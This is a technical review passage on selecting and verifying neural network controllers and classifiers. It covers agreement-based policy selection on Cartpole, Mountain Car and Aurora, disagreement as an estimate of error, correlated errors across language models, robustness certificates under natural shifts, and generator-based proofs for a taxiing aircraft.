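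Mountain Car has only two inputs, the position and speed of a car that must build up momentum to climb out of a valley. The new conditions moved the goal further up the hill and started the car on the other side of the valley floor, already rolling away from the goal. Here 12 of the 16 policies succeeded, and the procedure kept five, all among those 12. However, the reported five combine the results of three removal rules, each of which kept only three policies. The default rule kept policies 8, 10 and 15, and each of the other two kept 2, 4 and 15.

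Aurora, the most realistic of the tasks, is a congestion controller, which decides how fast a computer sends data over the Internet. Sending too fast causes delays and lost packets, while sending too slowly wastes capacity. The neural network takes 30 inputs, made up of three statistics for each of the last ten time steps. Two of the statistics describe how delays are changing, and the third is the ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged. The network's single output changes the sending rate. Earlier work had checked Aurora against individual properties.

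Aurora trained on a simulated link with one sender and one receiver, and began each episode by sending at 0.3 to 1.5 times the link's capacity. In the new conditions it began at two to eight times capacity, and the link could store only a few waiting packets, so the link dropped most of the excess. Amir and colleagues picked 16 of more than 100 controllers for their high training rewards. Only seven coped with the new conditions. The procedure kept three of these seven, and the first four controllers it removed were the four worst. Training rewards would have been a poor substitute for the procedure, because controller 16 scored below controller 15 in training but above it in the new conditions.

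They repeated the experiment with 16 controllers trained on episodes of 400 steps instead of 50. Eleven generalized, and the procedure again kept only good ones. The procedure also succeeded when they drew the link's properties from two bell-shaped distributions instead of a uniform one. But the scores depend only on the domain, so this second check only tested whether the same policies remained good under other distributions.

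The 2024 version added a task without reinforcement learning. Networks received ten numbers between −10 and 10 and learned to output the sum of the first two. The new domain ran from −1,000 to 1,000. Amir and colleagues trained 50 networks and built the pool from the five that did best on the new domain and the five that did worst. The procedure removed all the bad networks within three rounds and ended with three good ones, including the best. Leaving out the 40 networks in between made good and bad networks easier to tell apart than in an ordinary batch.

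How impressive this is depends on how often a random choice would have done as well. For Cartpole, only 10 of the 560 ways to pick 3 of the 16 policies select 3 of the 5 good ones, so a random choice would do as well 1.8% of the time.

| Pool | Candidates | Good in new conditions | Kept, all good | Chance that a random pick of this size is all good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 16 | 5 | 3 | 1.8% |
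| Mountain Car | 16 | 12 | 5 | 18% |
| Aurora, short episodes | 16 | 7 | 3 | 6% |
| Aurora, long episodes | 16 | 11 | 3 | 29% |
| Arithmetic | 10 | 5 | 3 | 8% |

For Mountain Car, the chance of random picks succeeding rises to 39% if one counts the three policies that a single rule kept. Even with that figure, they would succeed on all four benchmarks (with the short Aurora episodes) only about once in 27,000 attempts. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the results as a whole, although the Mountain Car result alone is weak evidence.

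### What the selections reveal about the hypothesis

The five pools contained 40 good networks and 34 bad ones. The procedure removed all the bad networks, but also 23 (58%) of the good ones. Removal is therefore only modest evidence that a network is bad, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.7.

Survival is much stronger evidence, since 43% of the good networks survived and none of the 34 bad ones did. The observed ratio of these survival rates is infinite, but zero out of 34 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8% among bad networks, which would make the ratio about 5. This calculation also assumes that the networks are independent, but each network's score depends on the rest of its pool.

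Amir and colleagues tested that dependence in Mountain Car, where good policies had outnumbered bad ones three to one. They kept the four bad policies, combined them with every subset of a given size drawn from the good ones, and reran the procedure for each combination.

| Good and bad policies in the pool | Runs | Runs that kept a bad policy, default rule | Runs that kept a bad policy, largest-gap rule | Chance of picking a good policy: before, default rule, largest-gap rule |
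|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 4 | 66 | 1 | 0 | 71%, 99%, 100% |
| 8 and 4 | 495 | 72 | 9 | 67%, 95%, 99% |
| 6 and 4 | 924 | 375 | 80 | 60%, 86%, 96% |
| 4 and 4 | 495 | 372 | 120 | 50%, 74%, 87% |

With equal numbers of good and bad policies, the default rule left at least one bad policy in three-quarters of the runs. With two good policies and four bad ones, the chance of picking a good one rose from 33% to 54% under the default rule and 63% under the largest-gap rule. The procedure removed every bad policy in the main experiments, but in these pools it helps without reliably removing them all. The hundreds of runs all reuse the same four bad policies, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs would.

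Good policies don't have to be in the majority. In Cartpole, 11 of 16 policies were bad, but the bad ones disagreed with each other more than the good ones did. Amir and colleagues measured this disagreement among the networks the procedure had removed. In Cartpole, the average PDT was 4 between good policies and 8.4 between bad ones. The gap was even wider for the Aurora controllers with long training episodes (9.3 against 25.3), but much smaller in relative terms for those with short ones (20.7 against 26.2). In the arithmetic task, where the correct answer can lie anywhere between −2,000 and 2,000, the averages were 180 and 299.

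These averages support the hypothesis as a tendency but not in its literal form, since good networks also differ a lot somewhere in the domain. A PDT reflects the worst input in a box, and the policy may never reach that input in practice. In Cartpole, for example, the box includes a cart at the far right of the platform moving left at full speed under a pole that is falling quickly. Two policies could respond to this very differently and still both balance the pole in every real run. This may be one reason the procedure discards so many good policies.

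### Whether cheaper methods would do

The verification took a lot of computation for such small networks, which had two or three hidden layers of at most 64 units. Cartpole needed 48,000 queries, and some Aurora queries reached the 12-hour limit. Amir and colleagues therefore replaced the verifier with searches for the largest disagreement that took less computation. Any disagreement such a search finds is real, but it may miss a larger one, so it may underestimate the PDT but cannot overestimate it. If it underestimates some pairs more than others, the ranking can change.

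Gradient search adjusts an input in the direction that increases the disagreement. A one-step version found the same PDT as the verifier for 70 of the 120 pairs of short-episode Aurora controllers, and a many-step version did so for 104. With either version, the largest-gap rule still kept a bad controller, while the other two rules kept only good ones. On the long-episode controllers, even the one-step version matched the verifier on 111 pairs, and the procedure kept no bad controllers.

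Gradient search did much worse on Cartpole and Mountain Car, where it also had to satisfy the condition that both outputs have the same sign. In Mountain Car it matched the verifier on only 38 of 120 pairs and failed to produce the required outputs on 47. Selection based on its results kept bad policies under all three rules in both tasks. But as Amir and colleagues describe them, these searches start from a single point, such as the centre of the domain. They don't report trying restarts from many random points, a common improvement that takes little extra computation.

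Random sampling was a stronger baseline than gradient search. Amir and colleagues drew 1,000 inputs from each domain and used the largest disagreement between policies on those inputs as the PDT.

| Pool | Result with gradient search | Result with 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Kept bad policies under every rule | Kept only good policies |
| Mountain Car | Kept bad policies under every rule | Kept bad policies |
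| Aurora, short episodes | Kept a bad policy under the largest-gap rule | Kept a bad policy under at least one rule |
| Aurora, long episodes | Kept only good policies | Kept only good policies |
| Arithmetic | Not tried | Kept only good networks |

In Cartpole, sampling with the default rule kept the same three policies as verification. In the arithmetic task with the largest-gap rule, it kept all five good networks and none of the bad ones, which is better than the verifier's three. Sampling did at least as well as verification in three of the five pools, with a tiny fraction of the computation.

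In Mountain Car, sampling clearly did worse. With the largest-gap rule, it kept 12 of the 16 policies, at least two of them bad. Over a third of the pairs produced no negative output on any of the 1,000 samples, so half of the distance measure could not be estimated for them. But Mountain Car has only two inputs, so a grid of a million points would have covered its domain in steps of about 0.003 in position and 0.0005 in speed, and networks this small can evaluate a million points in seconds. The comparison therefore shows that 1,000 samples were too few, not that the task needed a verifier. The case for verification is better in Aurora, which has 30 inputs, too many for a grid to cover.

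The last alternative Amir and colleagues tested was the variance of an ensemble, a common measure of uncertainty based on how much the outputs of several networks vary on the same input. For Cartpole, they searched all 560 groups of three policies for the one with the lowest variance on 10,000 random inputs. That group included a bad policy. Besides replacing proof with sampling, this test scored groups by variance instead of largest disagreement, and picked a group directly instead of removing outliers step by step. These other changes probably caused the failure, not the lack of a proof, since sampling the largest disagreement worked in Cartpole with only a tenth as many inputs.

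No independent group appears to have published a replication. The two versions of the study come from the same researchers and share the Cartpole, Mountain Car and Aurora experiments.

### When agreement and correctness come apart

Amir and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee correctness or generalization. In the heater example, it can fail when it compares the faulty policy f, a slightly weaker copy 0.9·f, and the correct policy g. On [0, 3], the two faulty policies never differ by more than 0.1, while g differs from them by up to 4 and 3.9, respectively. The faulty policies score about 2 and g scores 3.95, so the procedure removes g and keeps the two policies that cool a freezing room.

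A pool with no good networks is also a problem, because the procedure removes outliers until the remaining networks have similar scores, and it always returns some networks. Those scores can be similar but still high, so a designer should check the PDTs of the final group. All five pools in the experiments contained both good and bad networks, the arithmetic pool by design. The experiments therefore show how well the method separates the two when both are present, but not how often it would approve a pool in which every network shares a fault.

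The method also assumes that each input has one right answer. If a robot can pass a pillar on either side, good policies may split into two groups that disagree completely whenever a pillar is ahead. The method would tend to keep the larger group, which would not hurt the robot's performance. But a group of bad policies that happened to agree could remain after the method had removed both groups of good ones.

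The designer also has to know the range of possible inputs. For Aurora, translating levels of congestion into limits on the 30 inputs took expertise in networking. Setting limits is even harder if the inputs come from another neural network, such as one that processes camera images, because its outputs have no obvious physical limits. Amir and colleagues obtained some of their ranges by running the trained policies in simulation.

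If a good simulator of the new conditions exists, a designer can use it to select policies directly. Amir and colleagues used simulators this way to find out which policies were good. The agreement method is most useful when the designer knows which inputs are possible but can't simulate what would happen next, or doesn't know how likely each input is. The benchmarks don't include such a case, because Amir and colleagues couldn't have checked the result without a simulator.

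### Disagreement as an estimate of error

Research on image classifiers has tested the link between agreement and accuracy on far more networks, though it estimated agreement from samples rather than proving it. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained the same architecture twice on the same data and measured how often the two networks disagreed on new, unlabelled images. This rate was close to the networks' error rate.

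Their explanation is that training runs are calibrated as a group. Suppose that on each image in a certain group, 90% of runs would answer "cat" and 10% "dog". The runs are calibrated if 90% of those images show cats and 10% show dogs. A randomly chosen run is then wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and two runs disagree with the same probability, 2 × 0.9 × 0.1. But if every run calls a certain dog a cat, disagreement on that image is 0 and the error rate is 100%.

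Calibration is least certain on unfamiliar data. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) found that calibration can get worse as disagreement increases, which is when one most needs the error estimate. Checking calibration on a new dataset also requires labels, which one could use to measure the error directly.

D'Amour and colleagues found a large gap between disagreement and error when they tested their classifiers on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 51% of the images, but each copy was wrong on 74%, so both must have given the same wrong answer on at least 23%. A larger classifier, whose copies all started from the same pretrained weights, had 25% disagreement and 48% error, which also implies identical mistakes on at least 23% of images. Comparing copies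 trained with different seeds therefore revealed many of the failures on ObjectNet but missed a substantial share that both copies had in common.

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a way to correct for some of this. They compared hundreds of networks on more than 20 shifts between datasets. On many of these shifts, a network's accuracy on the new data was, after rescaling, almost a linear function of its accuracy on the old data. The agreement between pairs of networks followed nearly the same line. One can therefore fit the line using agreement, which needs no labels on the new data, and use it to predict a network's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the old data.

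For satellite images from new times and regions, for example, the accuracy line had a slope of 0.952 and an intercept of −0.163 on the rescaled axes, and the agreement line had a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121. For a network with 80% accuracy on the old data, the accuracy line gives 74% on the new data and the agreement line gives 75%. On shifts where the pattern held, such predictions were off by at most 2 percentage points on average.

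The pattern failed for tissue images from a new hospital and for wildlife photographs from new camera locations. The linear fit for accuracy was poor in both cases, with an R² of 0.26 for the tissue images and 0.74 for the wildlife photographs, where 1 is a perfect fit. The fit for agreement was also poor, at 0.23 and 0.42, so a user could have seen without any labels that the prediction was unreliable. The Karenina procedure has no such warning sign, because it treats agreement in the new domain as a sign of correctness without checking how agreement and correctness were related in the old one.

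*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) later tested ten ways of predicting performance on new data, including agreement, using 1,444 models and 29 datasets. Most did well on artificially corrupted images but generally failed on natural shifts, such as new camera locations or image styles. Earlier studies had most often tested such methods on artificial corruptions.

Amir and colleagues discarded candidates that performed poorly in training before comparing the rest. This is sensible if poor training is the main danger. But Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that when labels are noisy and inputs include irrelevant features, classifiers that are more accurate on familiar data can be less accurate on new data. Under those conditions, selecting by training performance could remove the candidates that generalize best before verification begins.

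### Errors that models share

Language models are a demanding test of the idea that each system fails in its own way, because different companies build them with different architectures and data. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the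 models become more capable.

Two papers from 2026 support the same conclusion. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, the best single model on 90.5%, and at least one model on 98.4%. A rule that removes the models that disagree most with the rest could easily have discarded the best one.

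These results don't carry over directly to small control policies, because language models learn from much of the same text and a multiple-choice question may have one especially tempting wrong answer. The results still contradict the hypothesis as a general law, and they suggest that shared faults become more of a problem as systems improve. Sixteen policies that differ only in their seed share their architecture, simulator and reward, so they have even more in common than models from rival companies.

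How much seeds matter also varies between control tasks. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents with ten seeds on each of 18 simulated control tasks. Each agent had two critics, which are networks that estimate future reward. Across tasks, the disagreement between an agent's two critics early in training explained 77% of the variation in how much the seeds later disagreed in their estimates of reward. A designer might therefore be able to tell from a single training run whether different seeds will diverge. On tasks where seeds hardly diverge, both good and bad policies will tend to agree with their peers, so a proof of agreement will be weak evidence that any of them generalizes.

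## Controlled comparisons: do certificates against modelled changes carry over to natural ones?

Comparing networks with one another cannot expose a fault that they all share. A robustness certificate instead checks a single network, proving local robustness up to a stated size of change. That size is usually tiny, whereas fog, a tilted camera or an unfamiliar runway can change an image a great deal. Certificates could still be good evidence about natural changes if networks that are robust to tiny changes also tend to be robust to large ones. Several groups have tested this, mostly on image classifiers.

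### How a certificate works

A certificate starts from one input, such as a photograph that the network classifies correctly. The engineer chooses a way to measure the size of a change and a limit ε. The inputs within ε of the original form a ball around it, and the verifier has to prove that the network gives the same answer for all of them.

The norm determines the shape of the ball. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so every pixel may change by up to ε at once. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so small changes to many pixels add up.

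A classifier's certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. For a policy, the certificate concerns the chosen action. In an example by Marzari and colleagues, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, and the verifier checks that no reading within the limits of sensor noise makes the robot drive forward.

Networks trained in the ordinary way rarely have useful certificates, so developers train for them. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) describes two such methods for policies that estimate the value of each action and pick the highest. SA-DDQN adds a penalty to the training loss if a change within the ball could give another action a higher estimated value than the preferred one. RADIAL propagates intervals through the network to bound each action's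 value, and penalises cases in which another action's upper bound exceeds the preferred action's lower bound.

Randomized smoothing also works for networks that are too large for most verifiers. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and returns the class that the network picks most often. The certificate applies to this voting procedure, known as the smoothed classifier, and not to the original network. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, give the certified L2 radius as

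R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is the probability of the most common class under noise, p_B is that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33) = 0.58. The formula works because moving the image slightly barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so the vote can't change much. In practice, the probabilities are estimated by random sampling, so the certificate holds with high confidence rather than with certainty.

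### Why a natural change can leave the ball

Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. This gives 3,072 values, scaled here from 0 to 1. Brightening the image by adding c to every value puts it at an L2 distance of c·√3072, or about 55.4c, from the original.

Sun and colleagues report an average certified radius of 0.461 for standard smoothing on these photographs, counting misclassified images as 0. A brightness change of 0.461/55.4 = 0.0083, or about two steps of 1/255, reaches that radius. A change of three steps, which few people would notice, exceeds it.

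This problem is worse for larger images. At 224 × 224 pixels, the size Sun and colleagues used for ImageNet, changing every pixel's brightness by one step moves the image a distance of √150,528/255 = 1.52, about two and a half times the average radius of 0.600 they report for that dataset.

The same CIFAR-10 radius allows one colour value in one pixel to change by almost half its range. An L∞ ball instead allows every value to change a little, but none to change a lot. With ε = 8/255, it contains every brightness change of up to eight steps on the 0–255 scale. But it excludes a one-pixel sideways shift if a black area borders a white one, because the values along the border change by their full range.

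A certificate leaves open what happens outside its ball, so any link between certificates and natural robustness has to come from measurements.

### Policies under changes of brightness and viewpoint

Korkmaz tested policies that play Atari video games from screen images. The changes to these images included brightness and contrast, blur, compression artefacts, small rotations and shifts, and a slight change of perspective. Korkmaz measured the impact of each change as the share of the achievable score that the policy lost. An impact of 0 means no loss, and 1 means the score fell to the game's minimum. All results are averages over ten runs.

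For ordinary policies, these simple changes did about as much damage as an attack tailored to the policy. In the game BankHeist, the smallest perspective change tested had an impact of 0.998, compared with 0.982 for the attack.

Korkmaz then applied the same changes, at the same settings, to policies trained with SA-DDQN and RADIAL on two games. In seven of the twelve combinations of game and change, all three kinds of policy lost about 99% of their score or more. The other five were as follows:

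| Game and change | Ordinary training | SA-DDQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist, brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 |
| BankHeist, compression artefacts | 0.984 | 0.960 | 1.000 |
| BankHeist, blur | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 |
| Pong, compression artefacts | 0.962 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Pong, blur | 1.000 | 0.805 | 0.901 |

The largest differences favour certified training, above all for blur in BankHeist, which hardly affected the SA-DDQN policy. But the ordinary policies had already performed very badly in these settings in the first experiment, so ordinary training had almost no chance of outperforming certified training.

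Korkmaz's main evidence against certified training comes from varying the strength of each change. At brightness offsets between 3.1 and 20, the adversarially trained policy collapsed almost completely, while the effect on the ordinary policy was negligible. Pixel values in these games normally run from 0 to 255, so even an offset of 20 is modest. Ordinary policies also did better across wide ranges of contrast, rotation and compression.

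*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites the study as showing that certified adversarial training limits generalization. The results support the narrower conclusion that this training can make a policy much more fragile to some changes and less fragile to others. Korkmaz compared training methods but did not check which individual states had certificates. The edited game frames also only roughly approximate what a real camera would record in new conditions.

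### Certified classifiers in fog and frost

Sun and colleagues examined the certificates themselves. A certificate computed for a foggy photograph is still valid, in that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer throughout the certified ball around it. But the ball may be smaller than it would be for a clear photograph, and the answer may be wrong.

They trained smoothed classifiers on clean images and certified them on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which apply 15 types of artificial corruption to standard test images. They grouped the corruptions by spatial frequency. Fog, frost, snow, brightness and contrast are low-frequency changes, which vary slowly across a picture. Noise and pixelation are high-frequency, varying from one pixel to the next. Blurs fall in between.

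| Dataset and training | Clean images | High-frequency | Middle | Low-frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise only | 0.461 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| CIFAR-10, FourierMix | 0.535 | 0.521 | 0.473 | 0.384 |
| ImageNet, noise only | 0.600 | 0.385 | 0.228 | 0.155 |
| ImageNet, noise and consistency penalty | 0.736 | 0.581 | 0.382 | 0.220 |
| ImageNet, FourierMix | 0.750 | 0.567 | 0.387 | 0.239 |

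With noise-only training, low-frequency corruptions reduced the average certified radius by 35% on CIFAR-10 and 74% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, two methods designed to enlarge the radius on clean images had the same weakness. Networks trained for robustness without certificates kept high accuracy on these corruptions, so the corruptions were not simply too difficult.

Sun and colleagues trace the weakness to the noise used in training. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, but natural images have very little high-frequency content, so the noise changes that content most. Korkmaz gives a similar explanation for the game-playing policies.

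The proposed remedy, FourierMix, alters training images across the whole frequency range and penalises inconsistent answers. It enlarged the radii in every group, but on ImageNet the average radius for the low-frequency group was still 68% below the average for clean images. Adding a consistency penalty to ordinary noise training, without the altered images, produced most of the ImageNet gain.

Other experiments on corrupted images had mixed results:

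- *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found that all but one of its adversarially trained networks beat a standard network on CIFAR-10-C. It also warned that there is "no principled reason" to expect this.
- *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) improved accuracy on the same images with a new way of training smoothed classifiers. An older method that also searches for worst-case changes during training did no better than plain noise.
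- *TSS* (2020) certifies networks against chosen transformations instead of a ball of pixel changes. Training on Gaussian blur also helped against four other kinds of blur. But under severe corruption, its networks were less accurate than ordinary ones on brightness changes, although brightness was one of the four corruptions in their training.
- *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) reports higher accuracy than rival methods at every severity of CIFAR-10-C. The comparison is among adversarially trained networks, so it bears on which of these methods carries over best, not on whether adversarial training beats ordinary training.

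### Photographs from new sources

Computer-generated fog is still a modelled change. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers on unedited photographs and video frames. Many of the classifiers used adversarial training or randomized smoothing.

Taori and colleagues first had to separate robustness from general accuracy. Suppose one classifier drops from 80% on the usual test set to 75% on the new one, and another drops from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the new images but has lost 14 points rather than 5. They therefore used 78 standard models to fit a curve that predicts a model's accuracy on the new images from its accuracy on the old ones. A model's effective robustness is its actual accuracy on the new images minus the predicted accuracy, in percentage points.

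On ImageNetV2, a new test set that repeats the original collection procedure, robustness to adversarial attacks had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness. Knowing that a network resisted small worst-case changes was therefore almost no help in predicting how it would handle the new photographs. Their results for one architecture, ResNet-50, include networks trained for randomized smoothing with different amounts of noise:

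| Noise σ in training | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy under corruption | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.7% | 21% | 41.8% | 0.31 |
| 0.25 | 70.3% | 64% | 40.7% | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 64.2% | 61% | 39.8% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 53.1% | 52% | 34.9% | 0.12 |

Noise training tripled accuracy under attack but did not improve effective robustness. Accuracy fell on both clean and corrupted images, though more slowly on corrupted ones.

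The results were different for neighbouring video frames, where Taori and colleagues scored each network on the worst of up to 20 frames that look almost the same. Adversarially trained networks beat the prediction by an average of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on the other. Across the models with non-standard training, the correlation between attack robustness and effective robustness was 0.84 on the first dataset and 0.70 on the second. Since neighbouring frames differ only slightly, this is the natural change most like a perturbation within a small ball.

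Even so, the gain did not always mean higher accuracy on video. ResNet-50 networks with adversarial training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the first video dataset than the same network without it, and 0.7 points less accurate on the second. They lost less accuracy than expected from their ordinary accuracy, but their ordinary accuracy was much lower.

One result doesn't fit this pattern. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, an adversarially trained network with a denoising component beat the prediction by 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its counterpart without these measures. A painting of a dog is far outside any certified ball around a photograph of one, so robustness within such a ball can't explain the gain. The training or the denoising component probably changed which features the network relied on.

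These results suggest that a certificate is useful evidence about natural changes nearly as small as the certified ball, but weak or unpredictable evidence about larger ones.

### Letting a generator define the changes

One response is to replace the ball with a set of realistic changes. A generative model can learn from examples many of the ways snow can cover a street sign, though nobody can write down a formula for all of them. Such a model turns a few numbers, called latent variables, into an image. An engineer can connect its output to the classifier's input and verify the two as one network. The input domain is then a small region of latent values instead of a huge space of pixels.

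Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, modelled shifts with generators trained on pairs of original and shifted images. Each generator takes an original image x and latent variables z. For each x, the verifier has to prove that the classifier correctly labels every generated image with ‖z‖ ≤ δ. A larger δ allows a stronger shift.

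Many generators end in sigmoids, smooth S-shaped functions that, unlike ReLUs, cannot be split into a few linear cases. Wu and colleagues enclose each sigmoid between straight lines. If the verifier finds a counterexample that exists only because these bounds are loose, they tighten the bounds around that point and run the verifier again.

They applied the method to ordinary classifiers of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, with 100 correctly classified images for each type of shift:

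| Images and shift | Certified at δ = 0.1 | Certified at δ = 0.2 | Certified at δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Digits, slant | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Photographs, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Photographs, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The verifier had only 20 minutes for each image, so an image without a certificate is not necessarily a failure. The generator scales z by a learned factor, so the same δ can mean different amounts of change for different images and generators. These limits on δ can also exclude most of what the generator produces. If the latent variables follow a standard normal distribution, δ = 0.5 covers 38% of cases with one variable and 12% with two.

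Wu and colleagues also compared training methods on slanted digits. At δ = 0.1, they certified 62.4% of images with ordinary training and 73.8% with adversarial training against small pixel changes, so robustness to pixel changes partly carried over to slant in this case. Training on the slant itself gave the highest rate, 86.6%, but that network had an advantage because it was trained on the same model of slant that the verifier used.

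Accuracy was a poor substitute for verification. Invariant risk minimization, a training method meant to ignore features that are useful only in some environments, had nearly the same accuracy on generated images as adversarial training (78.7% against 79.5%). But Wu and colleagues could certify only 37.0% of the images with invariant risk minimization, half as many as with adversarial training.

### The taxiing aircraft

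For a policy, a generator makes it possible to verify whole trajectories. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft with a camera on its wing. (The lead author is not the Katz of *Reluplex*.) The network receives an 8 × 16 greyscale image and estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ. A fixed rule turns the estimates into a steering angle:

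φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

The aircraft's true position and heading then change according to

p ← p + v·Δt·sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L)·Δt·tan φ

where v is the speed of 5 m/s, L is the 5 metres between the front and back wheels, and Δt is the length of a time step.

The link from the aircraft's position to the camera image is still missing. To model it, Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 10,000 flight simulator images, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway. In a GAN, a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from the training images. This generator takes p, θ and two latent variables, which are meant to capture details such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. Combining the generator and controller gives a network with four inputs instead of 128.

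The proof divides all combinations of p and θ into small cells. For each cell, a verifier finds the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in the cell and all latent values. The equations of motion then show which cells the aircraft could reach next. A cell counts as unsafe if it is off the runway or could lead to an unsafe cell. The method overestimates what can happen, so it may label some safe cells unsafe.

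Katz and colleagues proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and brings it close to the centre within a few seconds. The guarantee covers every image that the generator can produce from the latent values they allowed.

But this proof relies on several substitutes for camera images of a real runway. The simulator replaces the camera, and the GAN replaces the simulator. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) explains that a smaller network then replaced the GAN's generator to make verification tractable. The images had also shrunk from 200 × 360 pixels in colour, or 216,000 values, to 128 values.

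A poor generator can also make the proof easier. One of the small generators that Katz and colleagues tried showed signs of mode collapse, meaning that its images varied too little. If a generator always drew the same clean centreline for a given position, the verifier would have fewer images to check and fewer chances to find a fault. An easy proof could therefore come from a good controller or from a generator that leaves out the difficult images.

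The annual verification competition doesn't test for this problem. Its dist-shift benchmark contains the queries about slanted digits mentioned earlier. The cGAN benchmark joins an image generator to a network that evaluates the generated image. The LinearizeNN benchmark is about replacing a network with simpler linear formulas, which can help with closed-loop proofs. Under the rules in the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues, tools earn points for correct verdicts about the networks as supplied. A tool can therefore get full marks on a benchmark whose generator produces unrealistic images.

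### How well the generator covers reality

In the coverage bound, Ψ is now the set of images that the generator can produce. Taken literally, the bound is useless here, because practically every real image is outside Ψ. The taxiing generator has four inputs, so it can reach at most a four-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space, and a real image will almost never lie exactly on that surface.

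Katz and colleagues accept that a generator is unlikely to reproduce a training image exactly, so they use a verifier to find the closest image it can produce and measure the distance between the two. The distribution of these distances over the training images shows which of several generators covers them best. It doesn't show how the controller responds to the difference between a training image and its closest match, or how far real camera images are from simulated ones.

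Wu and colleagues summarise a statistical guarantee that Wong and Kolter proved for generators like theirs. If the generator has been trained well enough, then with high probability a real shifted image lies within distance β of a generated image whose latent variables are no larger than α. Both α and β depend on the generator's training loss. Wu and colleagues concede that the guarantee's assumptions may not hold in practice, and recommend inspecting the generated images and the counterexamples.

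Even if the guarantee holds, a real image can lie up to β from the nearest generated image, and Wu and colleagues verify only the generated images. To cover the real ones, a verifier would have to prove the property for every image within β of a generated one. For the taxiing aircraft, this would bring back the 128 pixel values as separate inputs and lose much of the simplification that made the proof possible.

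If someone did obtain such a proof, the coverage bound for a single image would be the chance that a real image is farther than β from every generated one, which we can estimate from data. If 10,000 independent new images were all within β of a generated one, we could be 95% confident that at most about 0.03% of images from the same conditions are farther away. For a taxi run with 600 images, the union bound would still allow a chance of up to 18% that at least one is too far away. One such image would not necessarily push the aircraft off the runway, but the closed-loop proof would no longer cover that run.

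Pixel distance may also be the wrong measure, because a difference that looks small can still change the steering. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) makes a more relevant comparison by running the perception network on images from each source and checking its estimates against the true state, such as the aircraft's distance from the centreline. It replaces the earlier generators with a world model, a network that learns to simulate what the camera would show, and tests it on taxiing and on emergency braking, a benchmark it describes as still open.

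*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) contrasts the deterministic guarantees of generator-based verification with the probabilistic ones of randomized smoothing. But the deterministic guarantees cover only generated images, and the link from those to real images is statistical. That link also holds only for conditions like those in the data. A generator trained on dry runways provides no bound for wet ones, and Wu and colleagues note that collecting images of each new condition can be expensive. Engineers who have those images can also test the controller on them directly. The proof then adds coverage of generated images that weren't in the tests.

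## Inspections of trained policies: what counterexamples revealed

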